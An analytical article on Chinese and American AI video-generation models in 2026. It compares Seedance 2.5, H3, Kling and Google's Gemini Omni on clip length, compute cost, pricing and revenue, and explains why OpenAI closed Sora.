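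One of ByteDance's published prompts uses four images to stage a Peking opera scene. Image 1 shows Consort Yu, image 2 the Overlord, image 3 a male warrior and image 4 the setting. Instructions for the whole clip specify widescreen format, a cinematic look, and one continuous take with smooth camera movement. Three timed parts follow.

| Seconds | Performers | Action | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Overlord (image 2), then Consort Yu (image 1) | The Overlord spins, and the flags on his back sweep past the lens | Circles his upper body, moves out to a medium shot, then comes round to the consort |
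| 6–10 | Consort Yu (image 1) | She unfurls her long sleeves, half-turns, draws them back and looks towards the Overlord | Circles her, following the sleeves |
| 11–20 | All three | The warrior (image 3) flips onto the stage and fights the Overlord while the consort moves behind them; all strike a final pose | Pulls back slowly from the warrior to show the full stage |

The images determine only what the performers and the setting look like. The text describes all the movement, and the timestamps set when it happens. A user could replace image 1 to give the consort a different costume, or change the last pair of numbers to make the fight longer. Without timestamps, the model would have to decide how to divide the 20 seconds among the three performers.

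The flags briefly cover the view so that the camera can move from one performer to the other without a visible cut, a trick film-makers also use. The prompt includes no recording and no instruction about music, which leaves the sound to the model.

Users can also supply a clay render instead of describing the movement in text. In ByteDance's car-assembly example, the render controls the camera work, the order of assembly, and each part's position and path, while a single image controls materials, lighting and colour.

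An editing prompt instead lists what must stay the same. In a breakfast scene, the user keeps the characters, their actions and the visual style, and changes only the camera movement. In the first four seconds, the camera skims past the pan and follows the toast as it pops up. It then tracks a fried egg, rises to look down on the table, and ends on the hands and the two people. The model has to generate the same kitchen from angles the original video never showed.

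### Why 30 seconds is harder than 15

ByteDance hasn't published how strongly Seedance 2.5 compresses video. If it compresses as much as H3 does, a second of widescreen 720p video would take roughly 5,400 tokens.

| Request at 720p | Video tokens | Pairings per layer with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-second clip | 81,000 | 6.6 billion |
| Two separate 15-second clips | 81,000 each | 13.1 billion in total |
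| One 30-second clip | 162,000 | 26.2 billion |
| One 30-second clip with 30 seconds of reference video | 324,000 | 105 billion |

A single 30-second clip therefore needs twice as many pairings as two 15-second clips. The extra pairings connect the first half with the second, which lets a scar or a coat button in second 28 match its appearance in second 3. As with H3, the computing load from reference video is probably one reason for the cap on its length.

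ByteDance hasn't said whether it used sparse attention, fewer denoising steps or something else to keep the computation for 30-second clips manageable. Apiframe's *Seedance API*, a reseller's guide to the model, gives a typical wait of about 300 seconds.

Besides needing more computation, a longer clip has more chances to go wrong, and one bad moment can spoil all of it. If, for illustration, every five-second stretch had a 10% chance of a visible fault, a 15-second clip would be fault-free 73% of the time and a 30-second clip 53% of the time. Unbroken 30-second shots are also much rarer in edited film than short ones, so a model has fewer examples of how a long take develops.

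Extension avoids the growth in computation, but it carries errors forward because the model continues from material it generated earlier. If the first clip has turned a red coat slightly orange, the next clip starts with a slightly orange coat. The model may also keep the look of a scene but fail to continue the story coherently.

钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* reports a hands-on trial of Seedance 2.5 with six tasks on Jimeng. The testers first generated a fight between two swordsmen, then asked for ten more seconds. Faces, costumes and weapons stayed mostly the same. But the first clip had ended with the men back to back, and the extension held that pose too long before a new fight began with no build-up.

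Clips generated in one pass came out better. In a station farewell that relied on small facial expressions, the character's face, the lighting and the mood stayed consistent throughout. The original sword fight was fluid, and neither man's appearance changed between shots. The testers usually got a usable clip in one or two attempts, which reduces the repeated generation that users call "drawing cards". These are single examples from one set of testers, and the farewell involved very little movement, so they don't show how often the model fails.

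The reference test went less well. Seedance 2.5 was given 30 images, 30 seconds of video and 30 seconds of sound for a drink advertisement. It followed the illustration style and the camera work, but people in the clip picked lemons and the finished product was orange juice. Seedance 2.0 already had trouble combining references, and a higher limit adds more relationships between references for the model to handle. The clay render test went better, with the model turning a city of bare blocks into a ruined future city and keeping the buildings mostly in place.

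The service's moderation also rejected the prompts for both the farewell and the fight at first, although the testers saw nothing sensitive in the farewell. It accepted both prompts after cuts and rewording. Long, detailed prompts took longer and were more likely to be refused, which is a drawback for a model whose main selling point is detailed control.

### From the June preview to the released model

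ByteDance previewed Seedance 2.5 on 23 June at a Beijing conference held by Volcano Engine, its cloud business. The Next Web reported that the model can generate 30-second clips, accept up to 50 references, and produce native 4K video with 10-bit colour, which allows smoother gradients than ordinary 8-bit video. It also reported ByteDance's claim that the model follows prompts 20% better. A test version for businesses was already running.

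Seedance 2.5 launched with the announced clip length and number of references. Its resolution is less clear, because ByteDance's launch post doesn't mention 4K or any other output size. The post doesn't mention 10-bit colour either.

The 4K promise may have been partly a misunderstanding. *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation* (Schreiner, 2026) covers the same conference but attributes 4K to Seedance 2.0 in a subheading. The Next Web may have attributed Seedance 2.0's upgrade to Seedance 2.5, or ByteDance may have announced 4K for both.

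Later developer documentation lists much lower resolutions. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that offers Seedance 2.5 through its own service, lists only 480p and 720p, at 24 frames per second. Apiframe lists the same two resolutions. Magnific also offers 1080p, under the name "Seedance 2.5 Pro". The reseller Muapi sells a 4K option but says it enlarges the model's native 720p output.

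By November, ByteDance was promoting Seedance 2.5 for 1080p and 4K work. *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型* (杨, 2026) describes a draft mode in which the user picks a sample clip before paying for the final high-resolution version. The description doesn't specify whether the model generates the extra detail or a separate network enlarges the picture. Customers could evidently get 4K files by then, but there is no good evidence that Seedance 2.5 generates 4K natively.

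The opening date for API access is also uncertain. On launch day, TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026) said access was expected "soon" on Ark, Volcano Engine's platform for AI models. On 10 August, 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* quoted a recent advertisement from Higgsfield, an American start-up that sells access to other companies' video models. The advertisement offered new subscribers seven days of unlimited use once Seedance 2.5 arrived, so at least one large reseller apparently had no access in early August. The main API had probably opened by mid-November, when ByteDance was comparing its price per second with that of a cheaper version. Some resellers may have found other routes earlier. Muapi, for example, describes its service as an early-access build that runs through a deployment on Dreamina, ByteDance's video site for users outside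 China.

According to Cloudflare's document, developers can set a random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, but reusing it doesn't guarantee the same clip. Users therefore can't count on changing one word of a prompt and getting an otherwise identical video, which makes the editing tools more important. The document also says that ByteDance's face and deepfake detection can block reference images, even of invented characters, so developers have to send such images through a special library of virtual avatars.

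### What ByteDance admits and what it leaves out

ByteDance says in its launch post that Seedance 2.5 is weak at making complex motion physically plausible and at staying stable when several subjects interact. Seedance 2.0's test results already showed both weaknesses. When that model started from a still image, its motion scored 3.35 out of 5 on average, but only 3.00 for groups moving together and 2.87 for everyday physical reactions. Lip movements could also go wrong when several people spoke.

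These are difficult cases for any video model. When two fighters grapple, each covers parts of the other, and the model has to match each limb to the right body when it reappears. It also has to make a push on one body move the other correctly. A diffusion transformer learns such regularities from footage and has no separate simulation of weight or contact to check them against. ByteDance's orchestra example, with 18 reference images for the hall, soloists, players, choir and audience, is impressive partly because it comes so close to the admitted limit. But the performers mostly stay in their places, which makes the scene easier to generate than a crowded fight.

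The launch post gives no test scores, so readers can't tell how far Seedance 2.5 has improved on these points. ByteDance says the new model builds on Seedance 2.0's architecture, which it never described in detail. The company doesn't disclose the parameter count, the compression, the training compute or how the model connects a label such as "@Image 2" with a figure on screen. The Next Web reported that sound and picture now share one latent space. That would integrate them more closely than the two branches of Seedance 1.5 pro did, but the launch post doesn't confirm the report.

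It doesn't disclose the training data either. This is the most contentious omission, since Hollywood studios have demanded that ByteDance stop training its models on their copyrighted material.

### Robots, factories and cars

ByteDance also promotes Seedance 2.5 for uses outside entertainment. It says generated video can help train robots to see and handle objects, and can supply driving systems with situations that are rare in real recordings, such as extreme weather or complicated traffic.

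张 lists how the launch partners said they were using the model. The robotics company 穹彻智能 generates examples of different types of robot handling objects, instead of collecting them on each physical machine. 微分智飞, which makes flying robots, generates footage of obstacle avoidance, indoor navigation and target tracking. The machinery maker XCMG uses the model instead of filming or 3D animation to make training videos and step-by-step work instructions. The carmaker Xpeng has added it to an internal design platform.

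XCMG's use is the easiest to believe, because people will watch the video and can spot mistakes. Robot training is much more demanding. A video shows a gripper closing on a cup but doesn't record the motor commands or the force, so developers have to estimate those or get them from another source. If the cup bends like rubber in the generated clip, the robot may learn something false, so ByteDance's admission about physical plausibility matters far more here than in an advertisement.

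A convincing test would be to train the same robot system with and without the generated footage and compare how often each version succeeded with real objects. 张 reports no such result from any partner. Wang Shuai, an associate professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whom 张 quotes, views the model favourably but argues that these uses depend on getting the consequences of an action right.

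钛媒体's testers gave the model a photograph of a mechanical arm as a reference and asked for a simple industrial scene of it picking up an object. The joints moved broadly as requested, but the video looked more like an advertisement than factory footage and opened with an unrequested close-up of a fountain pen. When the testers asked the model to replace the pen with a phone, it did so quickly and left the rest unchanged. They concluded that the model suited product displays and marketing, but that their trial gave no basis for using it in industrial simulation or to generate production data.

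### Newer versions

On 12 November, ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 flash, a version that runs twice as fast and costs about a third less. It still makes 30-second clips but accepts fewer references.

| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 | Seedance 2.5 flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest single clip | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reference images | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| Reference videos | 3 | 10 | 5 |
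| Reference recordings | 3 | 10 | 5 |

ByteDance says Seedance 2.5 flash is better overall than Seedance 2.0 and closer to Seedance 2.5 than any other model is. It published two telescope advertisements made from the same prompt, one by flash and one by the full model. 凤凰网's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 flash* (2026) reports that the results were similar overall, but that flash produced more continuous action and the full model produced better close-ups. API access to flash was due to open on 15 November.

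Seedance 3.0 may follow in late December. The film-maker Junie Lau posted that date on social media on 30 November, according to TechNode. ByteDance had not announced a date or any features by the start of December.

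## Kuaishou's Kling, the market and the price of a clip

Kuaishou, which develops Kling, is relevant to whether China leads in video models, although it launched none on 31 July. It runs one of China's largest short-video apps, with about 412 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026, and Reuters placed it alongside ByteDance at the head of the market. Kuaishou is a listed company and has published Kling's revenue for most recent quarters. Because ByteDance is private and files no such accounts, Kling's revenue is the best evidence of how fast the market is growing.

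### From the first Kling to Kling 4.0

Kuaishou released the first Kling in June 2024. *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*, an article on the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), groups it with Runway, Pika, Hailuo and Vidu as the products that took video generation from demonstrations a few seconds long to usable footage. Creators still had to edit the footage and add captions and sound in other programs.

Kuaishou brought more of that work into the model late in 2025, according to its *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Kling O1 combined generation and editing, and accepted text, images, video and subject references together. Kling 2.6 added native audio, with voices, sound effects and background noise. It also let users copy a movement from an uploaded video onto a character from a photograph, a feature that spread widely on social media.

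Kling 3.0 followed in February 2026, with clips of up to 15 seconds, sound, and control over individual shots. In the second quarter, Kuaishou added 4K output, which it calls the first native 4K from any video model, and released a faster, cheaper version called Kling 3.0 Turbo. When H3 and Seedance 2.5 launched on 31 July, Kling already matched H3's clip length and exceeded its resolution, while Seedance 2.5 made clips twice as long as either.

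Kuaishou announced Kling 4.0 in September. The chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, told analysts on the third-quarter earnings call that it makes clips of up to 30 seconds, accepts several kinds of reference, and lets the user specify the image at several points in the clip (ITBear科技资讯, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿*, 2026). At first, only selected users got access, and only to a lighter version, Kling 4.0 Flash. 罗茂林's *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升* (2026) dates the full release to 15 October. Kuaishou therefore took about 11 weeks to match Seedance 2.5's clip length for ordinary users. The API opened on 28 October, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026).

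### What Kling earns

The early quarterly figures come from press reports of Kuaishou's results. *Kuaishou beats Q2 estimates with 13% revenue growth*, on Investing.com, covers the second quarter of 2025, and The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months* covers the third. The later figures come from company announcements, including the first-quarter results (Kuaishou, 2026) and the second-quarter results (Kuaishou, 2026).

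| Quarter | Kling revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | over 250 million yuan | |
| July–September 2025 | over 300 million yuan | about 20% |
| October–December 2025 | 340 million yuan | about 13% |
| January–March 2026 | over 650 million yuan | about 91% |
| April–June 2026 | over 850 million yuan | about 31% |
| July–September 2026 | no published figure | |

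Kling beat Kuaishou's early expectations. The company first aimed for Kling to earn $60 million in 2025, but by November it had raised its forecast to $140 million (Lv, 2025, *China's Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million*). Kling earned about 1.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Much of that growth seems to have come between December 2025 and March 2026, around the release of Kling 3.0. Kuaishou put Kling's annualized revenue at $240 million in December and about $500 million in March, roughly double. The March rate works out to about $125 million a quarter, or 850 million yuan at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, which is almost exactly what Kling earned from April to June. The 31% rise in the second quarter therefore probably reflects growth that had already happened by March, and monthly revenue looks roughly flat after that.

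ByteDance may have contributed to this. Seedance 2.0 came out shortly after Kling 3.0 and overtook it in popularity, according to the machine-written digest that accompanies Caixin's *China’s Tech Titans Tussle in AI Video Gold Rush* (2026). The timing fits, but Kuaishou hasn't explained the slowdown, and some of the spring's growth may have come from viral effects that soon faded.

凤凰网's *快手三季度由盈转亏* (2026) notes that Kuaishou gave no Kling figure for the third quarter. DoNews' opinion column *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* says brokers expected about 850 million yuan again. The column needs some caution, because it attributes a quarterly rise of almost 90% to Kling, while 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) attributes that rise to Vanchin, Kuaishou's separate platform for running AI models.

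The revenue category that includes Kling grew by only 1.5% from a year earlier, to 5.97 billion yuan. It also includes games and e-commerce, and *快手三季度亏损近10亿* (罗曾, 2026) reports that falling e-commerce revenue offset part of the growth in Kling and games. If the brokers were right, Kling alone added about 550 million yuan over the year, while the whole category grew by less than 100 million. Kling's revenue could have almost tripled in a year without growing since the spring.

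Cheng said Kling's revenue rose after the full release of Kling 4.0, as it gained users and earned more per paying user. The increase came after the third quarter ended, and Cheng gave no amount.

Kling also costs a great deal. Kuaishou's chief financial officer said research spending rose by about 1.5 billion yuan from a year earlier in the third quarter, mainly because of Kling. That increase is nearly twice the revenue brokers expected from Kling in the same period. Kuaishou also plans to spend 26 billion yuan on capital investment in 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025, mostly on computing power for Kling and other large models. DoNews puts Kling's 2025 net loss at about 1.9 billion yuan, on revenue of a little over 1 billion.

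### ByteDance, MiniMax and the forecasts

*三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (王慧莹, 2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that businesses related to ByteDance's Seedance earn around $2 billion a year, roughly enough to cover the computing costs of the Doubao chatbot. That would be four times Kling's annual rate in March. But ByteDance had denied the figure in June, and "related" businesses could include much more than sales of video clips.

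By contrast, anyone who runs MiniMax's H3 on their own machines doesn't have to buy each clip from the company. 王慧莹 considers this business model unproven. The millions of H3 downloads that MiniMax reports don't show that it works, because the company needs some of those users to pay for its hosted modules or its app.

Caixin's digest also cites a forecast from ByteDance's Douyin that businesses worldwide will spend $36 billion a year on AI video by 2030. ByteDance has an obvious interest in a high number. Kling's March rate and the disputed Seedance figure add up to $2.5 billion. If those two were the whole market, spending would have to nearly double every year from 2026 to reach Douyin's total. Other companies' sales somewhat reduce the required growth, but the forecast is still very optimistic.

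The number of clips is growing faster than revenue. People made more than 2 billion AI videos in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to the digest. Many of those clips were presumably free or nearly free.

"Fast-growing" is a fair description of Kling year on year. Even if its quarterly revenue stayed at the second-quarter level for the rest of 2026, its annual revenue would be about 3.2 billion yuan, roughly three times the 2025 total. The description fits the months just before the July launches much less well.

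### Who pays

Cheng told analysts that Kling's revenue comes mainly from companies that call the API and professional creators who pay for subscriptions. Kuaishou names film and television, advertising, e-commerce and games as its main professional markets. MiniMax aims H3 at much the same customers, listing advertising, e-commerce, product design and games.

Micro-drama producers are especially important in China. They need many cheap episodes quickly, and the small screen hides some faults. Kuaishou says the number of short dramas active on its platform on an average day rose by more than 350% between January and September. A similar figure in its second-quarter results includes live-action dramas as well as generated ones, so the rise doesn't come from AI alone. Kuaishou designed Kling 4.0 Flash partly for these producers, but Seedance is a strong competitor. DoNews puts Seedance's penetration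 of the short-drama industry at close to 95%, though it doesn't explain how this was measured.

Kuaishou can earn money from a generated drama even when it sells no Kling video, because producers buy advertising on its app to attract viewers. Daily spending on promotion for comic-style short dramas had peaked at more than 20 million yuan by the end of March. Online sellers also buy advertising on the app, using generated clips to promote their products. In the last quarter of 2025, advertisers spent 4 billion yuan on Kuaishou to place AI-generated marketing material, almost 12 times Kling's revenue in that quarter. This spending should not be counted as part of the video-model market, because it pays for advertising space and much of it might otherwise have gone to ordinary advertisements.

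Film and television producers bring Kling prestige and some demanding work. Kuaishou says Kling supplied hundreds of shots for the American series *House of David*, including battle scenes, and shots for the Chinese historical drama *Swords Into Plowshares*. Two advertisements made with Kling won one silver and two bronze awards at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in 2026. These examples show that foreign professionals will use a Chinese model, though Kuaishou doesn't disclose how much these customers pay.

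Kuaishou reported with its first-quarter results that a Kling effect called "Baseball Live" helped take the app to first place in Apple's App Store in 42 countries and regions, including Brazil and Germany. However, a viral effect can attract many consumers who never buy a subscription.

### The smaller makers

Several other companies compete for the same customers. Shengshu, which makes Vidu, has tailored its models to short-drama production and raised more than 5 billion yuan in three rounds over five months. PixVerse, from the start-up 爱诗科技, had more than 100 million users and over $40 million in annualised subscription revenue by October 2025. The company has since released a model that lets viewers change a video while it plays. HiDream, known in China as 智象未来, signed contracts worth over 400 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Kunlun Tech has its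 SkyReels models, and Alibaba has Wan and the newer HappyHorse.

The field is crowded, but some of its companies have invested in others. Alibaba has invested in PixVerse, Shengshu and Kling while developing its own models, according to 王慧莹. Baidu and Tencent have also invested in Kling.

Five Chinese video companies announced large investments within 20 days in July, worth nearly 30 billion yuan in total. Kling's $3 billion made up about two thirds of that and valued the business at up to $18 billion, or 36 times its annualized revenue in March. DoNews reports that the deal closed on 30 October and left Kuaishou with about 68% of Kling, which plans to apply for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027.

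Investors also welcomed H3. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 16% after the announcement on 31 July, according to The Standard, though other reports put the peak at 14%. They closed about 12% up. Investors were already expecting H3, so its arrival alone can't explain the jump. Its price, the promised weights or its good early results may have impressed them, but one day of trading isn't enough to tell which.

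But Kuaishou's shares fell in the autumn. They dropped 11.4% on 20 November, the day after the company reported a quarterly loss of 959 million yuan, and closed at HK$20.42, down from HK$63.26 at the end of 2025. Falling advertising and live-streaming revenue caused much of the decline, so the share price is a poor measure of what investors think of Kling.

### What 15 seconds cost

王慧莹 wrote in August that H3 costs 0.8 yuan a second at 2K. At that rate, a 15-second clip costs 12 yuan, or about $1.80. On launch day, 雷峰网 put H3's price at a third of Seedance 2.0's. But Caixin's digest puts the April price of a 15-second Seedance 2.0 clip at 13.8 yuan, which makes H3 only 13% cheaper.

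The discrepancy probably comes from the picture size. Neither 雷峰网's comparison nor Caixin's digest gives a resolution, but Seedance 2.0 offered nothing above 720p at launch. A widescreen 2K frame has four times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so 12 yuan for H3 buys a much larger picture than 13.8 yuan for Seedance 2.0.

The Standard gives a more exact version of MiniMax's claim, that H3's 2K video costs less than a third of what mainstream rivals charge. For that to be true, those rivals would have to charge more than 2.4 yuan a second at 2K, or 36 yuan for 15 seconds.

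This is plausible because ByteDance bills by the token. In June the standard version of Seedance 2.0 cost 46 yuan per million tokens, based on the report in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) that the new Seedance 2.0 Mini cost 23 yuan per million, half as much. At the standard price, Caixin's 13.8 yuan buys 300,000 tokens, or 20,000 for each second of video. (These are billing units and needn't match the tokens inside the model.) If the token count grew in line with the pixel count and the price per token stayed the same, larger Seedance clips would cost far more.

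| Size of the 15-second Seedance 2.0 clip | Seedance 2.0 price | H3's 12 yuan at 2K as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 720p | 13.8 yuan, April 2026 | 87% |
| 1080p | about 31 yuan, estimated | 39% |
| 2K | about 55 yuan, estimated | 22% |

MiniMax's claim therefore looks reasonable for customers who need 2K, at least against Seedance 2.0. ByteDance could narrow the gap by charging less per token for larger clips. The simpler claim that H3 costs a third as much as Seedance is misleading if it compares a 2K clip with a 720p one. It could also be true at the smaller size, but only if H3's 768p video costs about 0.3 yuan a second.

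A producer making micro-dramas for phone screens may have little use for 2K. For that customer, Seedance 2.0 Mini might be the better deal, though its picture may well be worse. If it uses as many tokens as the standard version, a 15-second clip costs 6.9 yuan, a little over half of H3's price at 2K.

These prices reflect competition as well as the cost of computing. In April, Seedance customers faced queues and minimum spending requirements, and ByteDance could charge more than its rivals. By June, ByteDance had joined a price war with DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Tencent, mostly over other kinds of AI model. H3 arrived six weeks later and added to the existing pressure on prices. Alibaba offered HappyHorse for free, which one of its own cloud executives considered unsustainable.

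### What a finished minute costs

A minute of film takes four 15-second clips. If only one clip in three is usable, the producer has to make 12 on average, and the minute costs three times the listed price.

| Model and date of price | Picture size | One 15-second clip | Finished minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3, August 2026 | 2K | 12 yuan | 144 yuan |
| Seedance 2.0, April 2026 | 720p at most | 13.8 yuan | 166 yuan |
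| Seedance 2.0 Mini, June 2026 | same as Seedance 2.0, assumed | 6.9 yuan | 83 yuan |

The minute of H3 video costs about $21. That is far less than hiring actors and a crew, but it excludes writing, editing and the hours spent choosing between clips.

A small difference in reliability can cancel out a difference in price. If a third of H3's clips are usable, each usable clip costs 36 yuan. Seedance 2.0 would match that cost if 38% of its clips were usable. Mini would be cheaper than H3 as long as more than about 19% of its clips were usable.

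There is little good evidence on these rates. 雷峰网 compared H3 with Seedance on a single prompt, a scene in which two magicians swap suit colours while their gloves stay the same. It found H3's success rate very high and Seedance's slightly worse, but a fight scene or a conversation might give the opposite result.

Clip length also affects the cost of usable footage. In the earlier illustration, with a 10% chance of a visible fault in every five seconds, 73% of 15-second clips and 53% of 30-second clips were free of faults. At the same price per second, a usable minute made from 30-second clips would cost about 37% more than one made from 15-second clips. The extra cost may be worthwhile in a continuous scene, because longer clips need fewer joins. Producers can also avoid paying full price for every failure by using a draft mode, such as the one ByteDance offers with Seedance 2.5 flash.

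## The American side: Google's models and the end of Sora

On 31 July 2026, any Chinese lead over the United States in video generation had to be measured mainly against Google's models. OpenAI had closed its Sora app three months earlier and was due to end developers' access to the underlying model in September. The start-ups Runway and Luma also sold video models.

### Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni Flash

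Google had two lines of video models in July. Veo, the older one, only generates video. Google released Veo 3.1 on 15 October 2025 with better native audio, including conversation and synchronized sound effects, according to Google's *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*. Users can specify the first and last frames and have Veo fill in the movement between them, or extend an earlier Veo clip. VentureBeat reported that the model accepts text, images and video clips, and can use up to three images as references for appearance and style. A later update, described in Google's *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video*, made better use of those reference images and added vertical video for phones.

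Gemini Omni Flash came out in May 2026. It combines video generation with Gemini, Google's family of language models, so users can make a clip and then ask for changes in conversation. Google Cloud's developer specification as of late July, *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, lists text, images and video as inputs, with up to 10 images per prompt. The Gemini app allows only five photos, according to Google. Omni generates its own sound, but according to the specification, it does not accept audio files, so users cannot supply a recording of the voice they want a character to have, as they can with H3 and Seedance 2.5.

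Omni Flash made clips of at most 10 seconds. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* calls this "a deployment decision rather than a model constraint", and eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* attributes the same explanation to Google. The explanation is believable because, with full attention, a 15-second clip needs 2.25 times as many token pairings as a 10-second one. Either way, customers couldn't buy a longer clip from Omni until November.

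Google was expanding in video in the weeks before the Chinese launches. On 16 July, it began adding Omni to Vids, its video editor for office users, for customers on most of its business plans (Google, 2026). In the spring, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* had described American developers as retreating from the consumer market. That description fit OpenAI, but Google launched Omni in its main consumer app a few weeks later.

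Omni has since replaced Veo in the Gemini app, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page still listed Veo among the company's specialised models in November.

### Google's releases since July

Google released Omni 1.1 Flash on 27 August, four weeks after H3 and Seedance 2.5. Its main addition was scene extension, which continues a video in 10-second steps up to a total of 40 seconds. According to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, the new model analyses up to 10 seconds of the existing video before continuing it, while previous models used only the final second. If a character left the frame three seconds before the end, an older model had no picture of them to work from when the character returned.

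The longer context probably makes extension require much more computation. Google hasn't published Omni's design, but if it uses full attention and the pairings for one 10-second clip count as 1, three extensions with one second of context each would bring the total for a 40-second video to about 4.6. With 10 seconds of context, the total would be 13, not far below the 16 needed to generate all 40 seconds at once. Even then, the last 10 seconds would have no direct connection to the first 20, so details could still drift from one extension to the next.

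Omni 1.1 Flash also accepts up to three seconds of video as a reference. In one of Google's examples, the user uploads videos of three dancers, and the model generates a dog, an octopus and a bear performing the three dances together in one room. Google doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each video or to all of them combined. Either way, it is shorter than the 15 seconds H3 accepts and the 30 seconds Seedance 2.5 accepts.

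The standard output is 720p, which users can upscale to 1080p or 4K. They can also make 360p drafts for a third of the cost and up to 60% faster. If a producer needs three attempts to get a usable clip, making three drafts and one full-size version costs a third less than making three full-size clips, provided the full-size version keeps what was good about the draft.

On 5 November, Google released Omni 1.2 Flash. It makes 15-second clips in one pass and costs 30% less (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Google also promises better consistency, more natural speech and closer adherence to references. In the Gemini app, only Google AI Ultra subscribers had access at first, while free users could try some of the new features in Vids and in Flow, Google's film-making tool (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

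Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 had offered 15-second clips since February, so Google took about nine months to match that length. By then, Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0 had reached 30 seconds. Google was clearly behind Chinese companies on clip length in both July and November, though length is only one measure, and a company might reasonably prefer to use its computing power to make better short clips.

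### How OpenAI left

OpenAI presented the first Sora model in February 2024 and released Sora 2 in September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the new model as more physically accurate and easier to control, with synchronized dialogue and sound effects. It came with a social app in which people could put themselves into short videos. The app topped the American App Store but showed signs of decline by early 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

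| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Released Sora 2 and the Sora app |
| 6 October 2025 | Opened Sora 2 to developers through its API |
| 12 March 2026 | Added longer clips, video extension and 1080p output to the API |
| 19 March 2026 | Added an editor to the app and website |
| 24 March 2026 | Announced that it would close Sora |
| 26 April 2026 | Closed the app and website |
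| 24 September 2026 | Scheduled removal of Sora 2 from the API |

OpenAI closed the Sora app, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that the company would not support video generation in ChatGPT either.

OpenAI's consumer Sora product has not been available since 26 April, according to a notice added to the Sora 2 launch post. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the same date and explains how users can export their videos before the company permanently deletes them. Customers can spend unused credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

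OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled both API versions of Sora 2 and the whole video interface for removal on 24 September, with no recommended replacement. The removal seems to have gone ahead. In October, *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) described Sora as closed worldwide, and by 19 November the main menu of OpenAI's *Changelog* and developer documentation had a section for audio and voice but none for video.

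Sora 2 was still on sale when the two Chinese models launched on 31 July, and software companies already using it could go on making clips for another eight weeks. But few developers would have started building on a model with a published end date, so OpenAI had stopped competing for new customers well before the API closed.

### Why OpenAI left

An OpenAI spokesperson explained the end of Sora to Engadget by saying that demand for computing power was growing as the company focused its work. The spokesperson said the Sora research team would continue with "world simulation", meaning models of how physical scenes behave, to help develop robots. Axios reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees the week before that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and other high-productivity uses.

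Reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* supports this account. Sora cost about $1 million a day to run while its users fell from about a million to 500,000, according to The Decoder's summary of the *Journal* story. At 500,000 users, that is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, which is a lot for a social app. Some retellings, including No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day*, describe this cost as a loss, but the loss would be smaller if Sora brought in any revenue.

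Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Kuaishou has accepted losses on a similar scale. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year. Kling reportedly lost about $280 million in 2025, and Kuaishou responded by spending more. However, Kling's revenue from professional customers was growing, while Sora's consumer audience was shrinking.

OpenAI also had other uses for the same chips. Futurism's *Slopped Out*, which also draws on the *Journal*, reports that the company wanted to free up computing power for coding and business products based on an upcoming model, code-named Spud. The Decoder adds that competition from Anthropic in those markets was the decisive pressure. Chips making free clips for a social app couldn't serve paying business customers, so Sora also cost OpenAI sales elsewhere. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* likewise describes the closure as shifting resources to more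 profitable investments.

Some evidence suggests that legal risk contributed to Sora's shutdown. AP (2026) reported that the app alarmed Hollywood and raised concerns about deepfakes. The Decoder mentions copyright problems and a fear among staff that low-quality videos would damage OpenAI's brand. But Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and, according to No Film School, learned of the shutdown only hours in advance. If lawsuits had been OpenAI's main worry, it would have been strange to give up an agreement with one of the most protective owners of film characters. ByteDance also faced demands from six Hollywood studios over Seedance 2.0 but kept developing it.

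The evidence that OpenAI couldn't make a competitive model is weak. TechInformed reports that OpenAI improved the API 12 days before the announcement and released a new editor 5 days before it. These upgrades show that OpenAI was still investing in Sora in March, but not that Sora 2 matched the best Chinese models. OpenAI's position has probably worsened since. According to The Decoder, it also cancelled all training runs for new video models.

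OpenAI therefore most likely closed Sora to use its computing power elsewhere, a choice that Sora's high costs and falling use made easier. The closure is weak evidence of whether American researchers can build good video models. But it does leave customers with fewer strong American products to buy, and it gave Chinese companies a chance to win Sora's former users, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

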